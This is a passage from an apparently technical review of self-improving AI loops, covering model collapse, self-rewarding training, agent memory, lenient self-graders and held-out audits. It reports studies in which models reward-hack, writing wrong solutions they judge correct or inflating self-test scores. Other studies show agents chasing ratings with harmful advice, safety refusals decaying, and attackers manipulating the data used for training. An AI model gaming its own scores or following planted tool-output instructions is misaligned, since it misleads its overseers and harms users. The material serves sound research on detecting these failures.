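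Even when $w$ is too high, anchor data keeps exploits to at most a share $w$ of the pool. With half anchor data, the pool settles at 50% template notes, so the assistant is useless half the time. Loosening the cut-off slows the growth of template notes as much as adding anchor data does. If the company kept half of its notes and used half anchor data, the share of template notes would stay at 1%.

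Ferbach and colleagues arrive at the same condition in a more general setting. Picking one item out of $K$ means keeping a fraction $1/K$, and they prove that the model stays close to the real data if $w < 1/K$. In the notation used here, their bound is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \leq \ln\frac{1-w}{1-wK}.$$

With four pictures to choose from, the bound is 0.41 nats when picks are a tenth of the training data and 1.39 nats when they are a fifth, and there is no bound when they are a quarter. The condition is cautious because it allows for items that become $K$ times as common in a single round, and most favoured items gain less. The cluster and crescent experiments used pairs ($K = 2$) and half real data, where there is also no bound, but they remained stable. Template notes, by contrast, gain the full factor of $1/k$ until they fill the kept set.

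This simple model leaves out several things that could speed up or slow the takeover. Fine-tuning doesn't copy proportions exactly, so the assistant might learn an easy template faster than its share of the data suggests, or keep its old habits. Its ordinary notes might also improve until some outscore the templates, but training could produce new exploits too.

The model also leaves out drift that selection doesn't cause. According to *RAG Collapse* (2026), a system retrained on its own output drifts even without a score, because a finite sample never represents its source perfectly and the system may not fit the sample perfectly. For example, if one note in 1,000 describes some rare fault, a random sample of 1,000 notes has a 37% chance of missing that fault, and the retrained assistant may then lose the ability to fix it.

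### When some of the selectors are hostile

Anchor data is also a weak defence against people who manipulate the selection. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extended the model of Ferbach and colleagues to a platform whose rival pays people to pick bad items. A fraction $\phi$ of the selectors follow a hostile reward $\tilde r$ instead of the users' reward $r$. When selectors choose among many items, the update rule implies that the average of $e^{r}$ changes in one round by

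$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(e^{r}, e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}.$$

Honest selection always raises the average, but attackers lower it only if they tend to favour items that users dislike. The number of attackers therefore matters less than which items they choose.

In a test on CIFAR-10, the simulated users preferred planes most, then cars, and so on through the ten classes. The attackers reversed 20% of the recorded preferences. When they picked the reversals that would do the most harm, the model came to generate mainly the three classes that users liked least. Random reversals had a milder and less predictable effect. The images did not look noticeably worse in either case.

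Wei and Zhang then mixed in real images, which pulled the class proportions back towards those of the real data but not towards what users wanted. Anchor data limits how far the loop can drift, but it can't correct a bad selection rule. The attack assumes a rival that has learned the users' preferences from its own customers and knows how many of its reversals will reach the training data.

### When an imperfect filter helps

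Training on unfiltered model output can leave the new model worse than the one that produced the data, a decline that researchers call *model collapse*. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a filter must be to prevent it. Their theory covers questions with two possible answers. Suppose a filter passes a fraction $a$ of the correct answers and a fraction $b$ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a model trained on what passes becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

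$$p_* = \frac{a}{a+b},$$

and perfectly wrong if it is above. The condition simply requires most of the kept answers to be correct.

With no filter, $p_*$ is 50%. A filter that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%, so even a generator that is usually wrong can produce useful training data. But in the first month, the support desk's scorer passes all the template notes and only 9% of the ordinary ones. If we count ordinary notes as correct, $p_*$ falls to 8%, so for this kind of error the filter is much worse than no filter.

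To test the theory, Feng and colleagues trained a model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values for 20.2% of new matrices. When it generated 50 candidate solutions per matrix, at least one was correct for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it ranked most likely was correct for only 19.2%. The model therefore often generated a correct solution but ranked a wrong one first.

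New models trained on 10 million unfiltered solutions did worse than the original model. With a perfect filter, the new models were nearly twice as accurate as the original. Imperfect filters also helped if they let through no more than about half of the wrong solutions.

A stronger model is not always a better filter. In a second test, Llama-2 wrote news summaries, and either Llama-2 or the stronger Llama-3 chose which ones to train on. Training on Llama-2's own choices produced a model that beat the original. Llama-3's choices were about as good as random ones, apparently because its judgements were less related to the kinds of summary Llama-2 wrote. The summaries Llama-2 chose also drew on news articles the original model had not trained on, so part of the gain came from new information.

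These results are encouraging for filters that make random mistakes. In the eigenvalue test, the researchers let wrong solutions through at random, so a new model could not learn to write a kind that was more likely to pass, and they retrained only once. A scorer with a consistent blind spot, used over many rounds of retraining, is a much harder case.

In *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that some earlier remedies cover only a single retraining step, and propose a filter that works in every round. A classifier is trained on the first model's internal representations of real images, and the filter discards generated images that the classifier is unsure about. They report better results than existing remedies on several image datasets, without collecting more real data. But classifier confidence was also the reward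 that made the CIFAR-10 classes unequal, so anyone using such a filter should check whether some kinds of image are becoming rarer.

In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), Gillman, Freeman and colleagues repaired generated items instead of discarding them. Their model turns text descriptions into human movements. In each round, a physics simulator adjusted the generated movements towards ones a body could perform, and the model trained on these along with real data. Without the repairs, the model had collapsed after 50 rounds, and its figures followed neither the text nor the laws of physics. With them, it avoided collapse even when there was as much synthetic data as real data.

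A repair step would help the support desk if a program could replay each kept note on a test machine and fix the steps that fail. If it repaired a fraction $c$ of the template notes before training, their monthly growth factor would fall from $w/k$ to $w(1-c)/k$. With half anchor data and a 10% cut-off, the template notes' share would shrink only if the program repaired more than 80% of them.

### Models that score their own answers

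STaR needs known answers, and later researchers tried to do without them. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) traces this work from STaR to Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model both writes and judges the answers. Researchers hoped the judging would improve along with the answers. According to the survey, the most important open problem in this area is whether a model can train its own checker without circular reasoning.

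The simplest self-made score is agreement. The model answers each question many times, and an answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. Suppose the support assistant trains this way on 100 cases. In 60 of them, it gives the right diagnosis 60% of the time. In the other 40, it gives the right diagnosis 30% of the time and one particular wrong diagnosis 50% of the time. Its accuracy starts at 48%. Training makes it always give its most common diagnosis in each case, so accuracy rises to 60%, but it now always gets the other 40 wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

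Further training can also undo the gain. If the assistant diagnosed a loose cable in all 100 cases, it would still earn the full reward because its answers would agree perfectly.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using agreement among 32 answers to each problem as the reward. Accuracy on held-out competition problems peaked at about double the original model's. On two of the three training sets, this method matched training with the correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell, while a model trained on the correct answers kept improving. The reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped when accuracy began to fall. After that, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer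 to almost every problem.

Shafayat and colleagues also saw a collapse when they trained for longer on one of the other two training sets, so a run that looks safe may only have stopped before it collapsed. They recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop.

Other experiments found similar failures at different points:

- *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps. For one problem about a sugar solution and another about a spinning wheel, the model's reasoning reached the right result, but it gave "0" as the final answer to both and received full reward.
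- In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority-vote training declined sharply after an early peak, especially on harder questions. A version that also used rephrased questions remained stable.
- In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement quickly reached its ceiling and accuracy levelled off at around step 125, but it did not collapse.

Collapse may also be harder to reverse than to prevent. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a preprint, describes a small test in which a model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter each. It mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. In some settings, a bonus for varied answers was strong enough to prevent collapse but too weak to reverse it.

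*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a self-scoring loop in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the model already gives it. This reward favors answers the model was already likely to give, which helps when those answers are usually the better ones. That fits the early gains in the experiments, but the reward can't correct a confident mistake.

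The problem persists even when the model is asked for an explicit judgement. In the preprint *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward depended on its own answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but late in training it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would judge correct. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented this collapse.

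That is far less trusted data than the support desk needs, since anchor data has to make up more than nine tenths of its training mix. The difference probably arises because the true answers were used in the scoring, so a misleading solution could lose its reward. The support desk's anchor notes only dilute the template notes, which still get top scores.

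## Deciding which memories an agent keeps

Template notes could spread through the support desk even if the company never fine-tuned its assistant. An agent with fixed weights can still change its behaviour through what it remembers:

1. The agent finishes a task and records the task and what it did. This record is an *episode*.
2. A grader gives the episode a score. The grader is often the agent itself, because nobody knows the right answer yet.
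3. When a new task comes in, the system retrieves stored episodes and adds them to the prompt. It may choose them by their similarity to the new task, by their scores or by both.
4. The agent imitates the retrieved episodes, and the result becomes a new episode.

This is the same loop as before, with retrieval in place of training. It can run faster because a bad note can mislead the assistant on the next case, rather than after the next month's fine-tuning. However, deleting a note is easier than undoing training.

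### Agents copy what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how closely agents imitate their memories. They studied one agent that writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks in network traffic. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent began with 100 or 180 examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under one of four rules for adding to its memory. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

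| What the agent adds to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Episodes that a language model approves (loose) | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Episodes that match the correct answer (strict) | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Xiong and colleagues' strict rule simulates a human reviewer by comparing each result with the correct answer. It therefore shows what a nearly perfect grader could achieve, not what a real reviewer would.

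Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled the one in a retrieved episode, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this *experience-following*. It helps when the stored output is right, but otherwise the agent repeats the mistake, which can then be stored as another episode for the agent to copy in later tasks.

To measure this spread of errors, they gave the driving agent the same retrieved episodes but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The agent immediately did better under every rule. When it kept everything or selected loosely, the gap between the two versions grew over the run. Under the strict rule the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own approved paths than with the correct ones.

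Loose selection nearly doubled accuracy on hospital records, even with a poor grader. The agent stored 1,781 new episodes but answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the stored episodes must have been wrong. Keeping everything was far worse, with about 87% of the agent's answers wrong. But the driving agent did worse with loose selection than when it added no new episodes.

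A system can also judge a memory by how well tasks went when the agent retrieved it, and drop the memories with poor results. When correct answers were used to judge the tasks, this improved all three agents, and accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When the language model's grades were used instead, that accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the same grader's mistakes affected both what the agent stored and what it dropped. Removing memories that the agent seldom retrieved was safer. It cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,881 episodes to 379 and lowered accuracy by about one point.

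### How inflated scores spread wrong memories

A lenient grader does further harm if the system keeps using its scores after storing the memories. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in a preprint, *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*. They had models answer factual questions and grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. These figures are rough. In a set of 300 Haiku answers that the researchers used for later tests, the model approved 144, of which only 15 were right, so it approved at least 45% of its wrong answers.

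The preprint's first theorem covers a memory with $W$ wrong episodes and $R$ right ones. Right episodes score 1. An honest grader gives wrong episodes a score of 0, and a lenient grader gives them $b$, a number between 0 and 1. The system retrieves each episode with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/T}$, the same weighting that Wettig and colleagues used to sample text, with $T$ as the temperature. Leniency then multiplies the wrong episodes' share of retrieval by

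$$A_{\text{ret}} = \frac{e^{b/T}\,(W + R\,e^{1/T})}{W e^{b/T} + R\,e^{1/T}},$$

which is never more than $e^{b/T}$.

Suppose the support assistant's memory holds 20 wrong notes and 80 right ones, with $b = 0.8$ and $T = 0.5$. A right note has a weight of $e^{2} = 7.39$. An honest grader gives a wrong note a weight of 1, so the wrong notes' share of retrieval is

$$\frac{20}{20 + 80 \times 7.39} = 3.3\%.$$

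The lenient grader raises the weight of a wrong note to $e^{1.6} = 4.95$, and the share becomes

$$\frac{20 \times 4.95}{20 \times 4.95 + 80 \times 7.39} = 14.4\%.$$

This is 4.4 times as high. If the assistant draws four notes independently for each case, the chance that at least one is wrong rises from 12% to 46%.

Picking notes at random would give wrong ones a 20% share, though, so even these inflated scores are better than none. In this model, leniency can at worst cancel the benefit of scoring, because wrong episodes never outrank right ones. Real graders can do worse than random selection. In a separate set of 50 factual answers that Asadolahi and colleagues examined, a right answer had only a 41% chance of outranking a wrong one, counting ties as half. The template notes, which outscore nearly every honest note, would also be retrieved more often by score than at random.

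Some agents retrieve by similarity alone, so inflated scores don't change which episodes they retrieve. The scores can still matter if the prompt displays them. Let $\tau(s)$ be the weight that the agent gives to a retrieved episode with score $s$. Leniency multiplies the influence of wrong episodes by $\tau(b)/\tau(0)$. If the support assistant follows 60% of the retrieved notes marked as successful and 20% of those marked as failed, marking a wrong note as successful triples its influence. If the system also retrieves by score, this trust factor multiplies the retrieval factor.

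These factors compare two memories at one moment. To describe the loop over time, Asadolahi and colleagues use a second model. Let $p$ be the share of approved episodes that are wrong, $\ell$ the share of wrong answers that the grader approves, and $s$ the share of right answers that it approves. The agent's error rate $e$ rises with $p$, and the approved memory moves towards the mix of what comes in:

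$$e = e_0 + \kappa p, \qquad p_{\text{next}} = \frac{e\,\ell}{e\,\ell + (1-e)\,s}.$$

For an agent that writes database queries, they measured $e_0 = 0.32$, $\kappa = 0.38$, $\ell = 0.76$ and $s = 0.90$. With these values, $p$ settles at 45%, close to the 42% they observed. Without feedback ($\kappa = 0$), $p$ would settle at 28%, and they conclude that errors compound through the memory.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Without memory, the agent got 47.6% of the questions wrong. If the same grader had approved 76% of those wrong answers and 90% of the right ones, 43% of the approved answers would have been wrong, even without feedback. The lower figure of 28% assumes an error rate of 32%, which the agent achieved only when it retrieved no wrong episodes marked as correct.

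The value of $\kappa$ is also uncertain because it comes from observation, not an experiment. The agent made more mistakes after retrieving wrong episodes, whether the questions were simple, moderate or challenging. But the agent can answer two similar questions about a confusing database wrong for the same reason, even if it copies nothing.

### Why a stronger judge can miss the same errors

An obvious remedy is to have another model regrade the memory. Whether this works depends on how the new errors relate to the old ones. Let $b$ now be the original grader's error on each episode, meaning its score minus the true value, and let $\nu$ be the checker's error. Asadolahi and colleagues split the checker's error into a part that repeats the original one and an unrelated part, $\nu = \beta b + \eta$. If the system moves every stored score some of the way towards the checker's score, the largest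 share of the variance in $b$ that it can remove is

$$\frac{(1-\beta)^2 \operatorname{Var}(b)}{(1-\beta)^2 \operatorname{Var}(b) + \operatorname{Var}(\eta)}.$$

Suppose $\operatorname{Var}(b) = 1$ and $\operatorname{Var}(\eta) = 0.5$. A checker that repeats none of the original error ($\beta = 0$) can remove 67% of the variance. One that repeats half of it ($\beta = 0.5$) can remove 33%, and one that repeats four fifths ($\beta = 0.8$) can remove only 7%. If $\beta$ is 1 or more, any move towards the checker makes the scores worse.

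At the support desk, a second language model might rate the template notes too highly for the same reason as the first, because both models learned from text in which a confident tone accompanied a real diagnosis. A larger model may make fewer mistakes overall and still make this one. A program that replays the fix on a test machine avoids this mistake because its result doesn't depend on the note's tone.

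Asadolahi and colleagues tested several checkers on the 300 Haiku answers. Before correction, the stored scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth.

| Checker | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Correlation of stored scores with the truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, asked again several times | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
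| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| A checker that looks up outside evidence | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Combining judges didn't help, because the two strongest tended to make the same mistakes (a correlation of 0.69). When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

The preprint calls independent errors necessary for correction. But under its own formula, any $\beta$ below 1 leaves some benefit, and GPT-5.4 did improve the scores a little despite its correlated errors. Independence is also not enough, since asking Haiku again gave nearly independent errors but little information about the truth. The evidence checker was much better on both counts, and for factual questions, looking up evidence is close to looking up the answer, so we can't tell from this test how much of its success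 came from independence.

### When self-graded memory helps

Self-graded memory can be useful even when the grader is lenient. Asadolahi and colleagues tested an agent on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions answered by writing SQL database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar episodes from memory, wrote a query, graded it and stored the result. It answered 54.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.4% for an agent with no memory.

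They then added a correction called LUCID, which lowers the stored score of any episode that looks wrong on evidence available without the correct answer. It flags a query for any of three reasons:

- The query fails, times out or gives different results when run twice.
- It returns nothing although the question expects an answer.
- It filters on a name that doesn't appear in the question, which suggests that the agent copied the name from another episode.

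LUCID missed many wrong episodes, but 90% of the episodes it flagged were wrong, compared with about 46% of all episodes. Demoting flagged episodes helps on average if this precision exceeds $h/(g+h)$, where $g$ is the gain from demoting a wrong episode and $h$ is the loss from demoting a right one. If $g$ and $h$ are equal, the threshold is 50%.

With this correction, accuracy rose to 56.9%, about 44 more correct answers than with self-grading alone. The gain was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.6) with one ordering of the questions and 3.9 points with the other. Two orderings of one benchmark are little evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere. The end-to-end test also had no control that demoted the same number of episodes at random. SQL is an easy case because a program can run every query.

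Asadolahi and colleagues accept that self-judged memory often helps. They cite ReasoningBank, which distils strategies from episodes it has judged to be successes or failures, and whose developers reported gains. Asadolahi and colleagues argue that self-grading works when an answer that looks right usually is right. Results from Xiong and colleagues' hospital agent suggest that a poor grader can also be better than keeping everything or learning nothing.

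### When remembered ratings change an agent's aims

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from an accurate memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave an agent past actions with their ratings, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the remembered ratings led Gemini 2.5 Pro to offer reassurance and suggest deep breathing to a user who had been shot. In a customer service case, the agent offered refunds nobody had asked for, because past refunds had received high ratings.

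In more than 60% of the cases, leading models, including GPT-5, chose actions that fitted the ratings but harmed the user or the business. Without the memories, no model ever did so. The researchers deliberately wrote a misleading pattern into the memories, so these figures measure how easily models follow such a pattern, not how often one arises in practice.

They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent whose memory grew as it worked. Its behaviour on ten test requests stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This is a single simulated run, but it suggests that checking a memory only every few months could miss the start of a problem.

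Useful memories may weaken safety training too. Shao and colleagues took a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, and had it distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary bug-fixing. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of them without the strategies but only 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Some of the drop in refusals might come from having any long text about coding in the prompt, and not from these strategies.

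An instruction to treat the memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. In the cases with misleading ratings, a similar instruction cut the rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. These precautions are easy to add, but both rates remained far worse than without memory.

The same study found that self-training reduced safety in every model tested. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding tasks, solves them and earns rewards for solutions that run correctly. Safety declined gradually when Shao and colleagues ran this training for 200 steps and tested the models on harmful requests every ten. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. A computer-use agent that trained on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

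The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. This fits Wang and Huang's argument that a system neglects the qualities its evaluation leaves out, since a reward for correct code doesn't depend on whether the model still refuses bad requests. But comparing models before and after training can't show whether self-generated data is worse for safety than other fine-tuning data.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

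Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, a preprint, propose testing each lesson before it enters memory. They had found that lessons written freely after an episode often helped on similar tasks but did harm where they didn't apply, and that broad lessons did the most harm. Their method, *falsification-gated self-evolution*, works as follows:

1. After an episode, a language model proposes up to three lessons. Each states when it applies, what to do, what should happen as a result and which program can check this.
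2. The system adds one lesson to the agent temporarily.
3. It runs the agent with and without the lesson on 8 tasks where the lesson should help, 16 counterexamples chosen to expose a lesson that is too broad, and 16 tasks that the agent already solves.
4. If the lesson passes the commit rule, the system stores it.
5. If it helps but fails on counterexamples that a narrower condition could exclude, the system narrows the condition once and tests it again. Otherwise it rejects the lesson.
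6. The system stops retrieving a stored lesson that later fails too often.

One lesson at the support desk might be that if a printer goes offline after a driver update, the assistant should restore the old driver and expect a test page to print. The first set of tasks would use other printers with the same fault. The counterexamples would include printers that went offline because of a loose cable.

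The commit rule has three parts, which the lesson must satisfy together:

$$G \geq 0.03, \qquad P \leq 0.05, \qquad D \leq 0.01.$$

$G$ is the average improvement on the tasks where the lesson should help. $P$ is the share of counterexamples on which the agent's score falls or the expected result doesn't appear. $D$ is the average loss on tasks the agent already solved, counting improvements as zero.

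One lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a user asked to reschedule. It produced a 10.4% gain but failed on 3 of the 16 counterexamples, such as requests to create a second event. After the system narrowed the lesson to cases with exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time, the gain fell to 7.6%, but the lesson passed all 16 counterexamples. The system rejected another lesson, which was to follow urgent instructions found in a tool's output. That lesson made some tasks faster but left the agent open to attackers who plant such instructions.

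One failure in 16 counterexamples is a rate of 6.25%, which is over the 5% limit, so a lesson has to pass all 16. Passing them all doesn't establish that the failure rate is below 5%. A lesson that fails on a tenth of such cases would still pass all 16 tests 19% of the time, and ruling out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 passes in a row. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter rule that uses confidence bounds and fresh tests, which are needed because a lesson adjusted to one set of tests may fit only that set. The gate in their experiments used plain averages instead of confidence bounds.

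In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that passed the usefulness threshold and would have been stored if that were the only test. Those lessons failed on an average of 22.8% of their counterexamples.

With DeepSeek-V3.1, the agent completed 78.8% of tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. The best rival method, which keeps revising a written playbook, completed 68.2% with the same model. About 3.6% of the agent's stored lessons were harmful, compared with 7.9% for that rival. Tang and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of the method at a time. The first column of results is for WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

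| Version | WebArena tasks solved | AppWorld tasks completed | Harmful lessons among those stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39.8% | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| Free-form lessons | 35.6% | 72.9% | 11.3% |
| No tests for usefulness on new tasks | 36.8% | 74.9% | 8.2% |
| No counterexamples | 37.4% | 75.8% | 10.6% |
| No tests on tasks already solved | 38.2% | 76.9% | 8.1% |
| No narrowing of lessons | 37.1% | 75.4% | 4.4% |
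| A language model as judge | 36.7% | 74.1% | 9.4% |
| No monitoring after storage | 39.0% | 77.2% | 6.5% |

Removing the counterexamples nearly tripled the share of harmful lessons but lowered the success rate on WebArena by only 2.4 points. A team that tracked only the average success rate could easily underestimate the damage.

The ablations support the design, but the overall gains are surprisingly large to get from stored lessons, so their size needs replication. The method completed 74.4% of AppWorld tasks with the small GPT-4o-mini, while a standard agent using the larger GPT-4o completed 39.5%.

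### What the tests cost and where they cannot run

Each candidate lesson needs 40 test tasks. If about 27% of candidates pass, as in the run with 380 candidates, the system uses about 146 test tasks for every lesson it stores, not counting retests. The reported experiments, including those on rival methods, took about 555,000 calls to language models and 841,000 calls to checking programs.

This method is practical when a program does the checking. If the support desk's engineers had to run the tests by hand and each test took an hour, storing 1,000 lessons a month would occupy more than 900 engineers full time. The company could limit the method to faults that a script can reproduce on a test machine, or to a few lessons that the assistant would use very often.

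Tang and colleagues exclude any task that no program can check reliably. This leaves out many of the situations in which Shao and colleagues saw agents pursue high ratings, such as those that depend on whether medical advice was good or a refund was fair. A language model could judge those cases, but using one in place of the checking programs raised the share of harmful lessons from 3.6% to 9.4%, even on tasks where better checks were available.

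Partial checks may still help. Asadolahi and colleagues suggest, for example, that a research agent could test whether its citations exist and support its claims. They also recommend deciding separately whether to store an episode and whether to trust it. The support desk could store a note without a score and automatically check whether the log lines it quotes appear in the customer's log and whether the customer reopened the case. A failed check would be a good reason to keep the note out of retrieval. If the note passed, an engineer would still need to test its diagnosis before the assistant treated it as correct.

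## Auditing the loop with held-out evidence

Engineers can test only a small share of the notes that a loop produces, so the company has to choose which ones. A *held-out audit* checks the loop against the gold measure, using data that did not shape the scorer, the selection or the training. Tang and colleagues test single lessons before an agent stores them, whereas an audit checks whether the whole loop still serves its target.

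### What to measure in each round

Four measurements catch different faults:

1. Success on fresh tasks. The newly trained assistant writes notes on cases that arrived after its training data, and engineers test those notes.
2. A random sample of the kept set, which contains what the assistant is about to learn.
3. A random sample of the rejected pile, which contains any useful notes that the scorer undervalues.
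4. Variety by domain, meaning each subject's share of the incoming cases, the kept set and the assistant's new notes.

Engineers should get the kept and rejected notes mixed together and without scores, so that a high score can't influence their judgement.

Success on fresh tasks is the measure closest to the target, but it reacts slowly. In the earlier case, where template notes take over even though half of the training mix is anchor data, template notes work 20% of the time and ordinary notes work 50% of the time.

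| Month | New notes that work | Template notes expected among 30 kept notes | Mean score of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 3 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 48.5% | 15 | 3.94 |
| 3 | 42.5% | 30 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 35.0% | 30 | 5.00 |

If engineers tested 200 new notes a month, each success rate would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. They couldn't tell month 2 from month 1, and even the 7-point fall by month 3 might be chance. The problem would be clear only in month 4, when half of the assistant's notes follow the template. Engineers can detect it much earlier in the kept set because the scorer concentrates the template notes there.

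*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) measured self-improving agents on held-out games at every checkpoint. The models' weights stayed fixed, and each agent wrote tools, strategies and notes that later copies of it could use. In the harder of two chess settings, the agent played 16 training games, 12 held-out games of the same difficulty and 12 held-out games against a stronger opponent at each checkpoint. It could study only the training games.

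Claude Fable 5's score on held-out games of the same difficulty rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, averaged over the last five checkpoints. Gains against stronger opponents were generally smaller or less consistent. In Go, Claude Opus 5 improved a lot, then dropped sharply at the final checkpoint because it made a mistake while building a tool. An audit that skipped that checkpoint would have missed the drop. With only 12 games, a single score can have a standard error of 14 points, so small changes between neighbouring checkpoints mean little.

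### How many kept notes to sample

If a share $e$ of the kept notes are exploits, a random sample of $n$ notes includes at least one with probability $1 - (1-e)^n$. For a 95% chance, the sample size has to satisfy

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)}.$$

| Share of exploits in the kept set | Sample size for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

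The formula assumes a large kept set. When the kept set has only 1,000 notes and 10 are exploits, a sample of about 260 is enough.

Reviewers can detect an exploit in the sample only if they recognise it, so no sample is large enough if nobody recognises the pattern. If reviewers recognise half of the exploits they see, the effective share falls from $e$ to $e/2$, and the sample sizes needed for shares of 10% and 1% rise to 59 and 598.

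The template notes are hard to recognize. One fails 80% of the time when an engineer follows it on a real case, but an ordinary note also fails half the time, so a single failure proves little. The engineer has to notice that the note claims a confirmed cause without giving evidence for it. Reviewers should therefore record why each note failed and group the reasons, because three notes that fail in the same way are much stronger evidence of an exploit than three unrelated failures.

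The success rate of the kept notes can't replace this reading. In the first month, 47% of the kept notes work, compared with 50% of ordinary notes. Detecting that 3-point difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 2,200 tests, but there are only 1,000 kept notes.

A sample of 29 can show that exploits are present but gives only a rough estimate of how common they are. If three of the 29 are exploits, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

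### Sampling the rejected pile and counting domains

A sample of the rejected notes is the company's only direct evidence of what the scorer wrongly discards. These 9,000 notes include the 500 one-line notes that work 70% of the time. A random sample of 53 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 500.

But the random sample would contain only about three notes of this kind on average, too few to show that they are better than the rest. The audit therefore needs two stages. Engineers first test a random sample to find kinds of note that do unexpectedly well, then test more notes of each promising kind. About 47 one-line notes would give the same 80% chance of distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 50% one. The second stage should use new notes, because the ones that made a kind look promising may have succeeded by luck.

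A random sample is a poor way to find a missing domain. In the earlier example, hardware notes were 20% of the pool but 3% of the kept set, so a sample of 30 kept notes would include about one. A program can count the domains in all 10,000 notes without using any of the engineers' time. The count shows that few hardware notes were kept, and testing a few dozen hardware notes shows whether they deserved to be left out. The company should also count domains in the assistant's new notes, because checking items one at a time can miss a loss of variety, as it would have with Ferbach and colleagues' pictures.

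### Why a system's own tests are not enough

Auditing would take much less work if the system could write its own tests. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined this with Atari games in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. A language model wrote one program to play a game and another to test the first. In each of ten rounds, the model saw both programs and the test results, then revised the programs. Its tests gave the playing program a self-score between 0 and 1. The researchers also measured the program's real game score in 30 episodes that the model never saw, under changed conditions, such as a game that sometimes repeated the previous action.

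Seven models wrote programs for five games. All 35 final programs had self-scores of at least 0.70, but 15 played worse than random. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect 1.00 in every game, including Seaquest, where its program scored zero.

Six of the 15 failures were in Pong, where random play scores −20.7 and the lowest possible score is −21, so those six were hardly worse than random. The hidden episodes also used conditions that the model couldn't observe, and even a careful test might have missed their effects. Still, a high self-score was clearly no evidence that a program worked.

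The self-tests didn't protect earlier progress either. In one run of the game Breakout, the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while nearly all of the program's own tests passed throughout.

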